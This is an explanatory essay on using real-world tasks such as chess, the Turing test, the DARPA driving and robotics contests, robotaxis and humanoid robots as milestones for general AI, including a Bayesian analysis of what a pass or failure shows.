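# Real-world economic tasks as milestones for general AI

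## What makes a test a milestone

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, across fields. Nobody can observe this generality directly, so many people have proposed testing for it with an ordinary economic task, such as holding a job, completing freelance projects for pay or running a business at a profit. Each of these is an operational test, meaning that it defines a capability by an observable performance and sets conditions for passing. Earlier operational tests came from outside the economy and included beating the world chess champion, passing for human in conversation and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

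The method goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 he set aside the question of whether machines can think, to avoid an argument over the meaning of "think", and asked whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed exchange. Such tests are useful because forecasters who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree that a program won a match on a certain date. A prediction that an AI will complete a named task under named conditions is much easier to score than a prediction of "general AI by 2030", whose author and critics may still be arguing in 2030 about whether it came true.

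The conditions of a test need as much care as the task. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including the scaffold, but concede that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on its scaffold.

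A milestone is an event that should change our estimate of how near general AI is. Clear rules are not enough to make a test a milestone, because we may still learn very little from its result.

### Rival definitions of general AI

The release of GPT-6 Astra also showed why people want a way to check claims of AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the beginning of the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that AGI had become more of a concept at the level of mission and spirit, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

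OpenAI's older definition of AGI was firmer. Its 2018 charter used the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties AGI to something people already measure, but leaves open whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and whether physical labor counts. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission and promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity, but does not define AGI.

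Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scheme instead. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, separate how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can handle. A general system, in their scheme, covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its level depends on how it compares with people on most of those tasks:

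- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

"Levels of AGI" places the chatbots of 2023 at the Emerging level. It matches OpenAI's definition of AGI to Exceptional and several other well-known definitions to Competent, so "AGI" can refer to the ability of a median professional or of one in a hundred. The paper also argues against defining AGI by economic value. Some abilities associated with intelligence have no clear price, and a system produces value only once somebody deploys it, which law or ethics may prevent even when the system is capable. The paper argues that a demonstrated potential to do the work should be enough.

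A third approach leaves out the economy. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains, following a standard psychological theory of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper states that its measure concerns human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level AI", and does not directly predict automation.

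A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A model that cannot store long-term memories scores below 100% in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, however much paid work it completes. A model with a perfect score might still do worse than tax lawyers and radiologists at their jobs, because the scheme leaves out specialized know-how. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence about capabilities will not end such disputes, since the parties often agree on what a system did and differ only on whether it counts. Appealing to the "human level" does not help much either. People vary in education, culture and access to tools, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that no agreed set of tasks or way of adding up abilities fixes the comparison.

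Many definitions of AGI come from the companies that sell the models, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes how closely these definitions follow the strengths of each company's own product. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reported in September 2026 that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived years ago, because language models handle an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, holds that a truly intelligent system should learn better from far less reading.

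### What a pass can prove

Given this disagreement, a good test would have a result that matters under several definitions of general AI. How much the result matters depends on which of three claims the test's supporters are making, and they often switch between them.

A test is *sufficient* if any system that passes it is general. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held roughly this view of Turing's conversation test. He thought nothing could pass it fairly without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. A test is *necessary* if any general system would pass it, so one clear failure rules generality out. Morris and colleagues apply this reasoning when they write that a system has not reached a given level if it cannot do a task that people typically can. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus once proposed five tasks for AGI, including understanding a novel and cooking in an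 arbitrary kitchen, but Morris and colleagues thought it unclear whether passing all five would be sufficient. The cooking task may not be necessary either, since a system could have every intellectual ability but lack the body needed to cook.

The weakest claim is that a pass is *evidence* of general ability, meaning that general systems pass more often than others do. Most useful tests support only this claim. Two kinds of error limit them. A false pass occurs when a system passes without the general ability the test was meant to show. A false failure occurs when a system has that ability but fails for another reason, such as a bank refusing to open an account for it.

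Bayes' rule gives the size of the step from a result to a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the system is general, divided by the probability of that result if it is not. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is general, and expects a general system to pass a test with probability 0.8 and any other system with probability 0.2. For a pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or a probability of about 31%, so even after a pass on this fairly good test, the observer should think that the system is probably not general. For a failure, the ratio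 is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1/4, and the odds drop to 1:36, or a probability of about 3%.

Other assumptions give quite different results from the same 10% start:

| Chance that a general system passes | Chance that another system passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 53% | 9% |

The strength of a pass as evidence depends mostly on the second column, the rate of false passes. A pass is close to decisive when false passes are rare and means little when they are common. The last row describes a test so hard that even most general systems would fail it, so a pass is strong evidence of generality but a failure is almost no evidence against it. A test is sufficient if the second column is zero, and necessary if the first column is 1.

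The same arithmetic applies if the hypothesis is "general AI will arrive within ten years" instead of "the system is general". Even a pass by a clearly narrow system can then be a milestone, provided such a pass is more likely if general AI is close than if it is not.

None of these probabilities comes from data. Nobody has a set of systems that are agreed to be general to try a test on, and the chance of a false pass depends on shortcuts that people may not have thought of yet.

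### Chess as a mistaken milestone

Some leading researchers misjudged that chance for chess. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote some of the first AI programs, called chess "the intellectual game par excellence". They wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength "would bring us within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes both passages as a lesson in humility.

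The belief was reasonable at the time. Early researchers' computers could not search through all the possibilities in chess, as the Computer History Museum recounts, so Newell and his collaborator Herbert Simon turned to heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to decide what is worth considering. If only humanlike judgment could narrow the search enough, a winning machine would need that judgment, which might well carry over to other problems. Simon predicted in the 1950s that a computer would be world champion within ten years. One skeptic, whose recollection appears in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, laughed at the prediction because the program behind it had never played a tournament game and showed nothing like master-level play.

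It took about forty years for a computer to beat the world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue, which had 256 processors and could analyze some 200 million moves per second, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Faster hardware had made possible the approach that the pioneers had ruled out. Chess programs have since passed a rating of 3000, while Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, peaked at 2882 on the same scale. Morris and colleagues nevertheless classify Deep Blue as a narrow system, at the Exceptional level for its one task, so its win was a false pass if the match is treated as a test of general ability.

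Newell and colleagues warned that a program might play excellent chess through some trick that resembled human thought no more than a wheel resembles a leg, and so explain nothing about the mind. They knew of no such trick, but they were wrong to treat that as good evidence that none existed.

Chess also looked like a better sign of general intelligence than it was because people who excel at it usually have many other abilities. A human grandmaster can nearly always read a contract, plan a journey and learn a new card game, whereas a machine may only be able to play chess. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applies the point to exams in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, saying that a machine with a high score on the bar exam cannot necessarily do what a person with that score could. According to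 Mitchell, the phrase "artificial general intelligence" caught on partly in reaction to Deep Blue, among researchers who thought their colleagues had settled for single tasks.

### The Turing test, passed

A test of conversation seemed harder to pass with shortcuts, since an interrogator can raise any subject. It also looked very hard for decades. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) records that the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in the early 1990s, ended in 2020 without anyone winning its grand prize.

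The first strong evidence of a pass came five years later. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 undergraduates and paid online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. Across 1,023 games, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reported that the journal PNAS has since published the study.

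Those scores depended on instructions to play a shy, slangy 19-year-old with limited knowledge of the world. Without the character, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style cannot be the whole explanation, because the machine had to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. That is fair, but a score that doubles with a change of instructions reflects manner more than intellect. The interrogators' behavior supports this reading. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in 12%, and a witness's *lack* of knowledge was one of the better clues that it was human. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence.

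Test conditions mattered here too. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) removed the time limit in a test of the older GPT-4, and only one participant misidentified the machine. But in a newer Finnish experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In only 36 games, judges with a modest ability to spot the machine could have produced the same result.

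Even if we accept GPT-4.5's pass in full, it settled little about general AI. GPT-4.5 came out before GPT-5, which Hendrycks and colleagues scored at 57%, and no company or research group stopped looking for AGI because of the result. The pass did establish that a machine can stand in for a person in a short text conversation without the other party noticing, which is a narrower finding of some economic interest.

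### Cohen's criteria for a useful test

The computer scientist Paul Cohen argued in 2005 that Turing's game was a goal and not really a test. It returned only a yes or no, gave a failed contestant no hint of what to fix, and was then so far out of reach that few researchers tried it. A test that every existing and foreseeable system fails has a likelihood ratio near 1, so researchers learn almost nothing from running it.

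Cohen wanted challenges with simple criteria for success and transparent scoring, objective and automatic where possible, that show entrants exactly what went wrong. The challenges should form a graduated series, each step slightly out of reach, with frequent rounds and changing rules. Entry should be cheap, and entrants should share their technology so that others can build on it. The task should give a system enough scope to make revealing mistakes. It should also require breadth, even if quality suffers. Cohen preferred a program that plays any two-person strategy game badly to one that plays chess brilliantly. Robot soccer, in which teams compete every year toward the distant goal of beating the human world champions, met many of these conditions.

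Breadth and ample opportunity for a system to fail help a forecaster directly because they make a false pass less likely, though still possible. One of Cohen's own proposals was a program that could write a five-page report on any subject. Chatbots now do this routinely, but writing about a wide range of subjects turned out not to require a wide range of abilities.

Some of the other criteria serve researchers better than forecasters. A cheap, frequent and automatically scored test shows developers how to improve a system, but it also lets them tune the system to the test until its score overstates its ability. Burnell and colleagues ask for private test items and independent verification largely for this reason. They also see a separate role for end-to-end tests, in which a system completes a whole project from instruction to result without people doing any of the steps in between. They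 argue that tests of single faculties can explain why a system fails, while trials in real settings are better at predicting economic effects.

Those trials are riskier than chess. A system that runs a business deals with customers, suppliers and money during the test, and its mistakes affect people who may not know they are part of an experiment. Morris and colleagues recommend testing dangerous abilities in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the world, but much of the appeal of an economic test is that it takes place in the real world. Anyone who proposes one as a milestone for general AI should be able to answer four questions: what a pass shows, what a failure shows, whether the test can be gamed, and whether it is safe to run.

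## The DARPA driving contests and the wait for driverless cars

Driving has one of the longest records of any real-world task used as a milestone. Millions of people drive for a living, and it is easy to see whether a car has reached its destination. Between 2004 and 2007, the US government ran three public contests for self-driving vehicles. Enough time has passed to check what people concluded from them.

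The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has funded military technology since 1958, organized the driving contests. DARPA normally pays chosen contractors to do research, but for these contests it announced a task and a prize and let outsiders compete. It hoped to reach people who would never have bid for a defense contract, and it hoped driverless vehicles would eventually replace the soldiers who drove supply convoys through dangerous areas. Teams had to pass qualifying trials before the main event. The format met several of Cohen's criteria for a useful test, since the scoring was simple and each round was slightly harder than existing machines could manage.

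### The three races

On March 13, 2004, 15 vehicles set off across the desert from Barstow, California, toward Primm, Nevada. DARPA had offered $1 million to the first team to complete the 142-mile course within ten hours (DARPA, 2014). None finished, and the best vehicle covered about 7.5 miles.

DARPA announced a second race the next day and doubled the prize. This time 195 teams entered, and on October 8, 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. Stanford University's entry, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, an average of about 19 miles per hour.

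The third contest, in 2007, took place in a staged town in Victorville, California. Vehicles had to merge, pass, park and cross intersections while obeying California's traffic rules. According to DARPA, it was the first time driverless vehicles had dealt with both human-driven and driverless traffic in an urban setting. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course. Boss, from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University, won the $2 million first prize. It took just over four hours, finishing 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's Junior.

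The 2004 result was a poor guide even to the following year. Every entrant failed mostly because the teams had had so little time, though the failure looked like evidence that the problem was far from solved. Some experts made a similar mistake about city driving. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task very hard to reduce to rules for a computer, but three years later six machines drove through traffic in Victorville.

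### How Stanley and Boss drove

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg whose computers controlled the steering, throttle and brakes. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team the route as a file of closely spaced GPS points, with the corridor width and speed limit for each stretch. Stanley therefore did not have to choose a route, but it had to stay inside the corridor and avoid any obstacles in it.

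The software first estimated the car's position and tilt from GPS, motion sensors and the turning of the wheels. Five laser scanners on the roof measured the height of the ground up to about 25 meters ahead, and the software marked an obstacle wherever nearby points differed sharply in height. A small error in the estimated tilt could make flat ground look like a wall. To correct for this, the Stanford team had a person drive Stanley over safe terrain. The software treated the ground the wheels had crossed as drivable and adjusted its settings until it stopped reporting obstacles there.

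The lasers' range was too short for speeds much above 25 miles per hour. A color camera covered more distance but could not measure the shape of the ground, so the team combined the two. The software learned the colors of the patch that the lasers had just found to be clear and searched the camera image for the same surface farther ahead. It relearned the colors continually as the ground changed. If the road looked clear for long enough, the car sped up. A planning program compared paths slightly to the left or right and chose one that avoided obstacles without swerving too sharply.

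Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, also had to cope with other drivers. DARPA again supplied a map in advance, this time of lanes, stop lines and parking areas, followed by a list of places to visit. Boss's software divided the work into three levels:

- The mission planner calculated the quickest route to the next place on the list, and found another if a road was blocked.
- The behavior program applied the traffic rules. It tracked nearby vehicles with lasers and radar, recorded which had reached a four-way stop first, and decided when to go or change lanes.
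- The motion planner generated many possible paths for the next few seconds, rejected those that led to a collision and steered along the best one left.

If Boss got stuck, recovery programs tried increasingly drastic maneuvers. Its engineers had decided in advance which kinds of objects and situations mattered and had written separate procedures for them.

The courses left out much of ordinary driving. The desert race had no moving traffic, because officials paused a slower vehicle whenever a faster one needed to pass. The town had traffic, with professionals driving the other cars, but no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Vehicles there kept to about 30 miles per hour. These limits, and officials' ability to stop any vehicle by radio, made the contests fairly safe to run. But because of the limits, winning did not show that a vehicle could drive down a normal street.

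### Promises with dates

In 2000, before the first race, Congress passed a defense law that set a goal for one-third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The law allowed for remote control, which is easier than autonomy, but the military still missed the goal by a wide margin. In 2014, DARPA was still describing efforts to improve and deploy such vehicles.

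Promises of driverless cars for civilians came later, some from people who had built the winning vehicles. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving project in 2009. Chris Urmson, the technical director of Boss, joined the project and later ran it. It became Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

| Forecaster | Promise or aim | What happened |
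|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix |
| Chris Urmson, 2015 | His 11-year-old son should not need a driver's license four and a half years later | No driverless service in the US was open to the public by then |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service by 2021 | Ford shut down its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
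| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla started a service in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each |

Forecasts this bad were common. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) revisited 20 predictions he had collected from major executives by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true. Some of the executives were raising money or selling cars, so their optimism is easy to explain. But Urmson knew the technology as well as anyone and had no obvious reason to mislead his audience about his son.

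### Driverless taxis in late 2026

People in a growing number of cities can now order a driverless car, though this came later than promised. Waymo, the largest US operator, provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times its 2024 total, and over 400,000 a week by February 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In late October it was operating in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as next.

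The most precise recent count covers California. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses regulators' data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier, although growth since the spring had been modest. Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city, but Bloomberg's estimates, collected in September in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars, about twice the total in a similar estimate from August 2025.

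At the start of 2026, Brooks pointed out that Waymo had not said when it would serve cities with heavy snow. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. Denver gets plenty of snow, but a September launch doesn't show how the service will perform there in January.

Waymo's American rivals are well behind. Amazon's Zoox uses vehicles without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In the summer of 2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, described the San Francisco service as still not really available to the public. Tesla's chief executive announced in October 2025 that the company would have 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but a month later he spoke only of doubling the fleet, to about 60. Tesla has since expanded to Houston. *Waymo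 adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the territory Waymo added in one week in October was about as large as Tesla's whole Houston service area. Brooks wrote in the summer that all of Tesla's taxis had a human driver on board or in a car following behind.

China's largest operator is Baidu's Apollo Go, whose competitors include WeRide and Pony.ai, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) reports that Apollo Go had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026 and drove about 34 million kilometers in the third quarter. That is about 21 million miles, compared with 33.3 million for Waymo in California alone. City counts can make these services look more developed than they are. Apollo Go sells fully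 driverless rides in Dubai but was still testing in London and Hong Kong, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026).

Driverless taxis remain a tiny part of road transport. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 300 million miles autonomously since the company began. Americans drive about ten thousand times that distance each year.

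### Why it took so long

The lag is the time between a system passing a test and the ability it tested coming into ordinary use. The first US driverless taxi service open to the public started thirteen years after Boss's win. Six years later, most Americans still cannot order such a ride where they live.

Much of the lag exists because a car can finish a course without being reliable. Suppose a car makes disabling mistakes at random, on average once every 200 miles. Its chance of completing a 132-mile course is e^(−132/200), or about 52%. That car might win a desert race, but a taxi service would need a much lower failure rate.

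Human drivers set a much higher standard. In the United States, roughly one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet were equally dangerous, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be about e^(−n/100 million), which falls to 5% at 300 million miles. An operator would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars had a lower death rate. The finishers of the 2005 and 2007 contests covered about 1,000 miles in total.

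Minor collisions happen often enough to measure sooner. Waymo reported 201 in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, however slight. Hubbard calculates a rate of 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters with comparable data.

Driving long distances also exposes cars to situations that test courses leave out. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stopped cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service. The confirmation step had been a sensible precaution for a small fleet and had worked in smaller outages.

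Handling other rare situations requires understanding what people are doing. Brooks describes an empty Waymo that repeatedly tried to squeeze past a delivery truck on a steep San Francisco street while the truck's driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet. Brooks stood in front of the car to hold it back. A human driver would have understood that the truck would be there for a while and turned around. The Waymo eventually turned around too, and Brooks inferred that a remote worker had redirected it.

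Waymo also depends on detailed maps of lanes, curbs, signs and signals, which it prepares before opening a new area. Like the files DARPA handed out, these maps save the car from working out the layout of a road as it drives. Waymo can still have problems on kinds of road it already uses. In May 2026 it stopped using freeways after several safety incidents, and it did not start returning to them until the end of July.

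Regulators and a lack of public trust have also slowed the spread of driverless cars. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was the first company to run a regular service in downtown San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in 2024. Waymo has fared better, and in August 2026 a California regulator approved its expansion across 18 counties.

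Driverless cars are also expensive to run. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, Hong reports, though some of the loss came from its other businesses. Removing the driver saves a wage but creates other jobs. Waymo needs people to clean and charge the cars, advise them remotely and rescue them when they get stuck, and it pays gig workers about $20 for small tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter without a rider.

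### Brooks's objection

Brooks has reviewed his own technology predictions every year since 2018, when many people considered them too pessimistic. He mainly objects that companies have changed what "self-driving" means. In 2017 it meant a car, often a family car, that would go wherever its owner told it without further human help. Companies now offer a taxi service in selected areas, with people standing by. Brooks argues that this falls short of "level 4" autonomy, in which a car handles all the driving under set conditions and never needs a person to take over.

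Arguably, this standard is too strict. Waymo's remote staff answer questions or suggest a path, but the car does the steering and carries out the maneuver. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels, classifies such advice as remote assistance rather than driving and allows it at level 4. Human taxi drivers also call dispatchers and tow trucks, and no one doubts that they can drive.

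How often the cars need help matters more than the label. California data compiled by Hubbard show 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is one every 204 miles, much less often than the "every few miles" that Brooks mentions as a common belief, though the count may miss help given to a car that keeps moving. If the stops occurred at random, a Waymo would travel the length of the 2005 course without one about half the time. City traffic is far harder than an empty desert track, but the DARPA contests allowed no such help.

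On this evidence, the reply is right about the driving. A car that goes 200 miles through city traffic between requests for advice is driving itself in any ordinary sense. But Brooks is right that the service still depends on people, as the San Francisco power cut showed when too few of them were available.

The choice of definition also affects how accurate Brooks's own forecast was. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He later acknowledged that Waymo offered something that looked and felt like this in San Francisco eight years before that date, but he did not count it because humans help the cars remotely and there are some limits on where the cars stop. If remote help is allowed, his prediction was much too pessimistic, or very nearly so.

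In the summer of 2026, Brooks relaxed the rule for a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and ruled out a fivefold increase the following year. Waymo had reached 15 by October. Even if it opened in all 15 cities on its "up next" list during 2027, it would have only 30, so this prediction will probably hold.

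### What the contests predicted

The contests were good evidence that driverless cars would eventually work. Before 2005, a reasonable person could doubt that any machine could handle a long stretch of rough ground, or other cars at an intersection. That doubt was hard to sustain after five vehicles finished the 2005 contest and six finished the next one, with different teams building them. These results were much more likely if driverless taxis were a couple of decades away than if they were impossible.

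The DARPA contests were poor evidence about when driverless cars would arrive. Six finishers in Victorville were about as likely if commercial service was 8 years away as if it was 18 years away, so the result did little to favor either forecast. The rate at which failures per mile were falling on ordinary streets would have helped distinguish them, but the contests did not measure it. Brin, Urmson and the others had good reason to expect driverless cars but hardly any basis for choosing a year.

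DARPA's *Grand Challenge* says more cautiously that the races helped create a research community which, a decade later, made fleets of autonomous vehicles "a near certainty for the first quarter of the 21st century". That forecast came true just in time, since Waymo had fleets in five US cities by the end of 2025. The contests, which people now say predicted driverless cars, also helped bring them about. Without DARPA's prizes, Thrun and Urmson might not have built the machines that led to Google's project.

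### Driving as a sign of general AI

The evidence that driving indicates general AI is much weaker. The argument for it rests on rare situations, in which a driver may need to interpret a police officer's gesture, a child chasing a ball or a half-unloaded truck. Anyone who thought a car could not operate commercially without understanding such things had reason to expect driverless taxis at about the same time as general AI.

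Waymo's 15 million rides in 2025 count against that view, since nobody regards its cars as general AI. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours because they already know a great deal about objects and other people. Waymo's cars lack that knowledge and make up for it with lasers, maps, hundreds of millions of miles of driving experience and human advisers. Commercial driving, like chess, turned out to be a test that a system could pass without general AI.

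A failure to drive is not very informative either. Chatbots were writing essays and computer programs for millions of people while driverless taxis still operated in only a few cities. Several definitions of general AI, including the one by Morris and colleagues, leave out physical tasks, so driving is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet them.

Many of the parts of driving that Waymo still passes to people require broad knowledge of the world. A car that handled them alone, in an unfamiliar city and without a prepared map, would be stronger evidence of general ability than more rides in San Francisco. A falling rate of requests for help would not be enough, because it could come from fixes for specific problems. After the power cut, for example, Waymo began updating its software with specific information about outages, which should help the cars at dark intersections but not around another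 half-unloaded truck.

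## DARPA's robot and hacking contests

After the driving contests, DARPA tried the same format on two other problems. In the Robotics Challenge (2012 to 2015), robots had to work in a disaster zone. In the Cyber Grand Challenge (2016), computers had to find and repair flaws in software. Its sequel, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the first two contests, the machines did poorly compared with people. By the end of 2026, an AI model could break into a simulated company network for less than $200, while most humanoid robots were still not doing paid work.

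### The Robotics Challenge

In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and radiation made parts of it too dangerous to enter. DARPA set up a contest for robots that could go in instead of people. Teams improved so much in the early stages that DARPA made the tasks harder, according to Defense One's *South Korean team wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2015). Twenty-three robots competed for a first prize of $2 million in the final, held in Pomona, California, in June 2015.

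Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks. It had to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve and cut a hole in a wall with a power drill. It then had to complete a surprise task, get through rubble and climb a flight of stairs. Three robots completed all eight tasks. The fastest, DRC-HUBO from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds.

DRC-HUBO had wheels on its knees, so it could kneel and roll across flat ground without balancing on two legs. KAIST also fitted the vehicle with levers that made the accelerator easier to press, which the rules allowed. IEEE Spectrum timed each part of the winning run. Driving took little more than a minute, but using the drill took about 11 minutes and the surprise task, moving a plug from one socket to another, took 13 and a half. The drill and plug tasks, which depended most on the robot's hands, took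 more than half of the run.

People controlled much of what the robots did. DARPA degraded the wireless links to imitate conditions inside a nuclear plant, which encouraged teams to give their robots some autonomy. Robots often stood motionless for minutes waiting for a better connection, as The New York Times' *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize* (2015) describes. In the winning run, operators marked where to cut the wall and DRC-HUBO made the cut by itself.

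Teams differed in how much they left to the robot. MIT's operators could point to an area that might contain a lever and let the robot plan its own movements. The University of Bonn had nine people controlling its robot more directly, at one point through a virtual reality headset. Both robots scored seven points and Bonn's was faster, so the rankings did not reward autonomy. *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* (Knight, 2015) quotes the contest's organizer, Gill Pratt, as saying, "They're mostly just puppets." People made many of the decisions even in the winning run, so it does not count as passing an end-to-end test.

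The public mostly remembered the robots' falls. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collected the teams' own explanations of what went wrong. Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got back up. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors. Small changes also caused trouble, as when KAIST had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practiced with.

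Only two of the teams that attempted every task would have got through both days without people physically rescuing their robots. One was Atkeson's own team, which chose not to rush and finished its first run about 30 seconds before the time limit. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that none of the robots could have coped with Fukushima.

The verdict in Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) was a little harsh. By Robohub's count, ten teams scored more than half of the available points, on a much harder course than the one in the 2013 trials, where tethers had caught any robot that fell.

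### Humanoid robots in 2026

Eleven years after the contest, humanoid robots bring in very little revenue. Agility Robotics has the longest commercial record in the field, and investors valued it at $2.5 billion when it went public in November 2026. In the first half of that year, it had $174,362 in revenue and sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). It had three robots at its flagship customer. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the buyer is a related party and deliveries start in 2027.

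Other manufacturers have shipped many more machines. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. Zhou puts the number working in the low thousands and thinks customers bought most of the others for entertainment. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that shipments quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms.

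Robots have improved more quickly in tests. In September 2026 the California company Figure published results from 30 homes that its robots had not seen before. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behavior. If failures were independent, a robot with a 56% success rate on each chore would complete three in a row only about 18% of the time.

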